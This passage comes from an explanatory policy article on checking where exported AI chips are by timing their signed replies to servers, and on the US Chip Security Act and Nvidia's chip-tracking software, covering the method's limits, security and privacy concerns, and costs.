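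distance ≤ (200,000 km/s × 0.010 s) ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The real distance is usually much shorter, because cables do not run in straight lines, routers add delays, and the chip needs time to sign. These delays can only make the chip seem further away than it is. A cautious official might use the speed of radio signals through air, about 300,000 kilometres a second, which would raise the limit to 1,500 kilometres.

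Timing a chip's signed replies to a server in Singapore is precise enough to show that a chip meant for a data centre in Johor is not in Shenzhen. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre, or about 17 by radio. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore rules Shenzhen out. A smuggler could not avoid the delay by relaying messages through a computer in Johor, because the chip in Shenzhen would still have to sign each reply, and the messages would still have to travel there and back.

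The same reply to a server in Hanoi would be much less useful, because Shenzhen is less than 900 kilometres away and the chip could be in either city. Officials would need a faster reply, or more servers. With three servers in different places, the chip must be in the area where the circles around them overlap.

### What a reply cannot show

A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is nearby. A congested network or a badly routed cable can delay a reply, so a slow one is only weak evidence that the chip has moved. Officials could repeat the test over several days and use the fastest result.

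A chip's failure to respond to a location check is harder to interpret, because the chip may be in China behind a firewall, but it may also be broken, in storage or on a network that its owner has cut off from the internet for security. If 9,900 of the 10,000 chips in Johor respond, an inspector knows which 100 serial numbers to ask about. Narrowing the search in this way may be the main practical benefit of location checks, because BIS has so few inspectors.

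The method also fails if someone extracts a chip's secret key. They could load the key onto an ordinary computer in Johor, which would pass the location check while the chip ran in Shenzhen. How likely this is depends on how well the maker protects the key. Extracting a key could be very rewarding, since the same technique might work on thousands of chips.

A reply also does not show who is using the chip. To find out, officials need the customer records that the data-centre control of November 2026 is meant to produce.

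### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require checks of this kind. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, shortly after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges.

The March version of the Chip Security Act did not make companies build in location tracking or a remote off switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). It accepted some existing business practices as security measures and let the Commerce Secretary waive parts of the rules if they would harm American competitiveness. The bill's supporters have described it as stronger than this. A House committee on China said it would require location verification, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

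The March text, which Rehman quotes, gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism must, as far as is practicable, allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. Both timed replies and periodic audits at the buyer's site would qualify. If the department chose audits, the act would mostly add to the work of inspectors and auditors. Rehman also objects to the deadline. At Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025, smugglers could move another 280,000 chips in a year.

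By 4 December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, and that the last committee chairman whose consent they needed had agreed. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century. The defence bill also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Its provisions on remote access might settle some of the doubts about BIS's authority over data centres.

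### Nvidia's software and the objections

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, described the reaction of Nvidia's representatives in private technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

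Nvidia's own actions have since weakened the objection. On 30 November it announced that it would require customers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland reports that the software can track processors' locations for American government audits, which suggests that tracking is feasible for at least some chips.

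The requirement could have helped with Megaspeed, which had real data centres and wanted to keep buying. It would probably do less against a buyer like the one in the Super Micro case, because a front company can promise to install software and then not do it. Someone would then have to notice that the chips had never reported and stop the next shipment.

Security is a more serious objection than feasibility. Any function that answers messages from outside gives hackers something to attack, and foreign buyers may suspect that it could also switch their chips off. A narrow design reduces these risks, because the chip needs only to sign a random number, without revealing what it is computing or accepting any other command. Outside experts could examine the code. But buyers would still have to trust that a later update would not add other functions, which a Malaysian hospital might accept but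 a foreign defence ministry probably would not.

The privacy risk depends on how precisely the system locates chips. A reply that places a chip within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore reveals little about its owner. But competitors or foreign spies could use a record of every chip's address, updated hourly, to see where a cloud company was expanding. Officials could limit this risk by collecting only a yes or no answer on whether each chip is in a permitted region.

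Opponents of the bill also worry about lost exports. But three companies that develop location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, told congressional leaders that better verification would speed up export approvals and increase sales. They made the argument in a letter that NBC reported and Sputnik's Chinese-language service relayed, and admitted that they would profit from the bill. Their argument is plausible if BIS approves verified buyers faster, but neither the five-country rule nor the March text of the bill, as published accounts describe them, guarantees that.

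The direct cost of verifying chip locations is probably small compared with the price of the chips. Even at $100 a chip, verification would add about 0.3% to a $31,000 purchase. Following up on chips that failed to respond would cost more. If 1% of a million chips abroad were unresponsive at any time, officials would have to investigate 10,000, many of them broken or unplugged.
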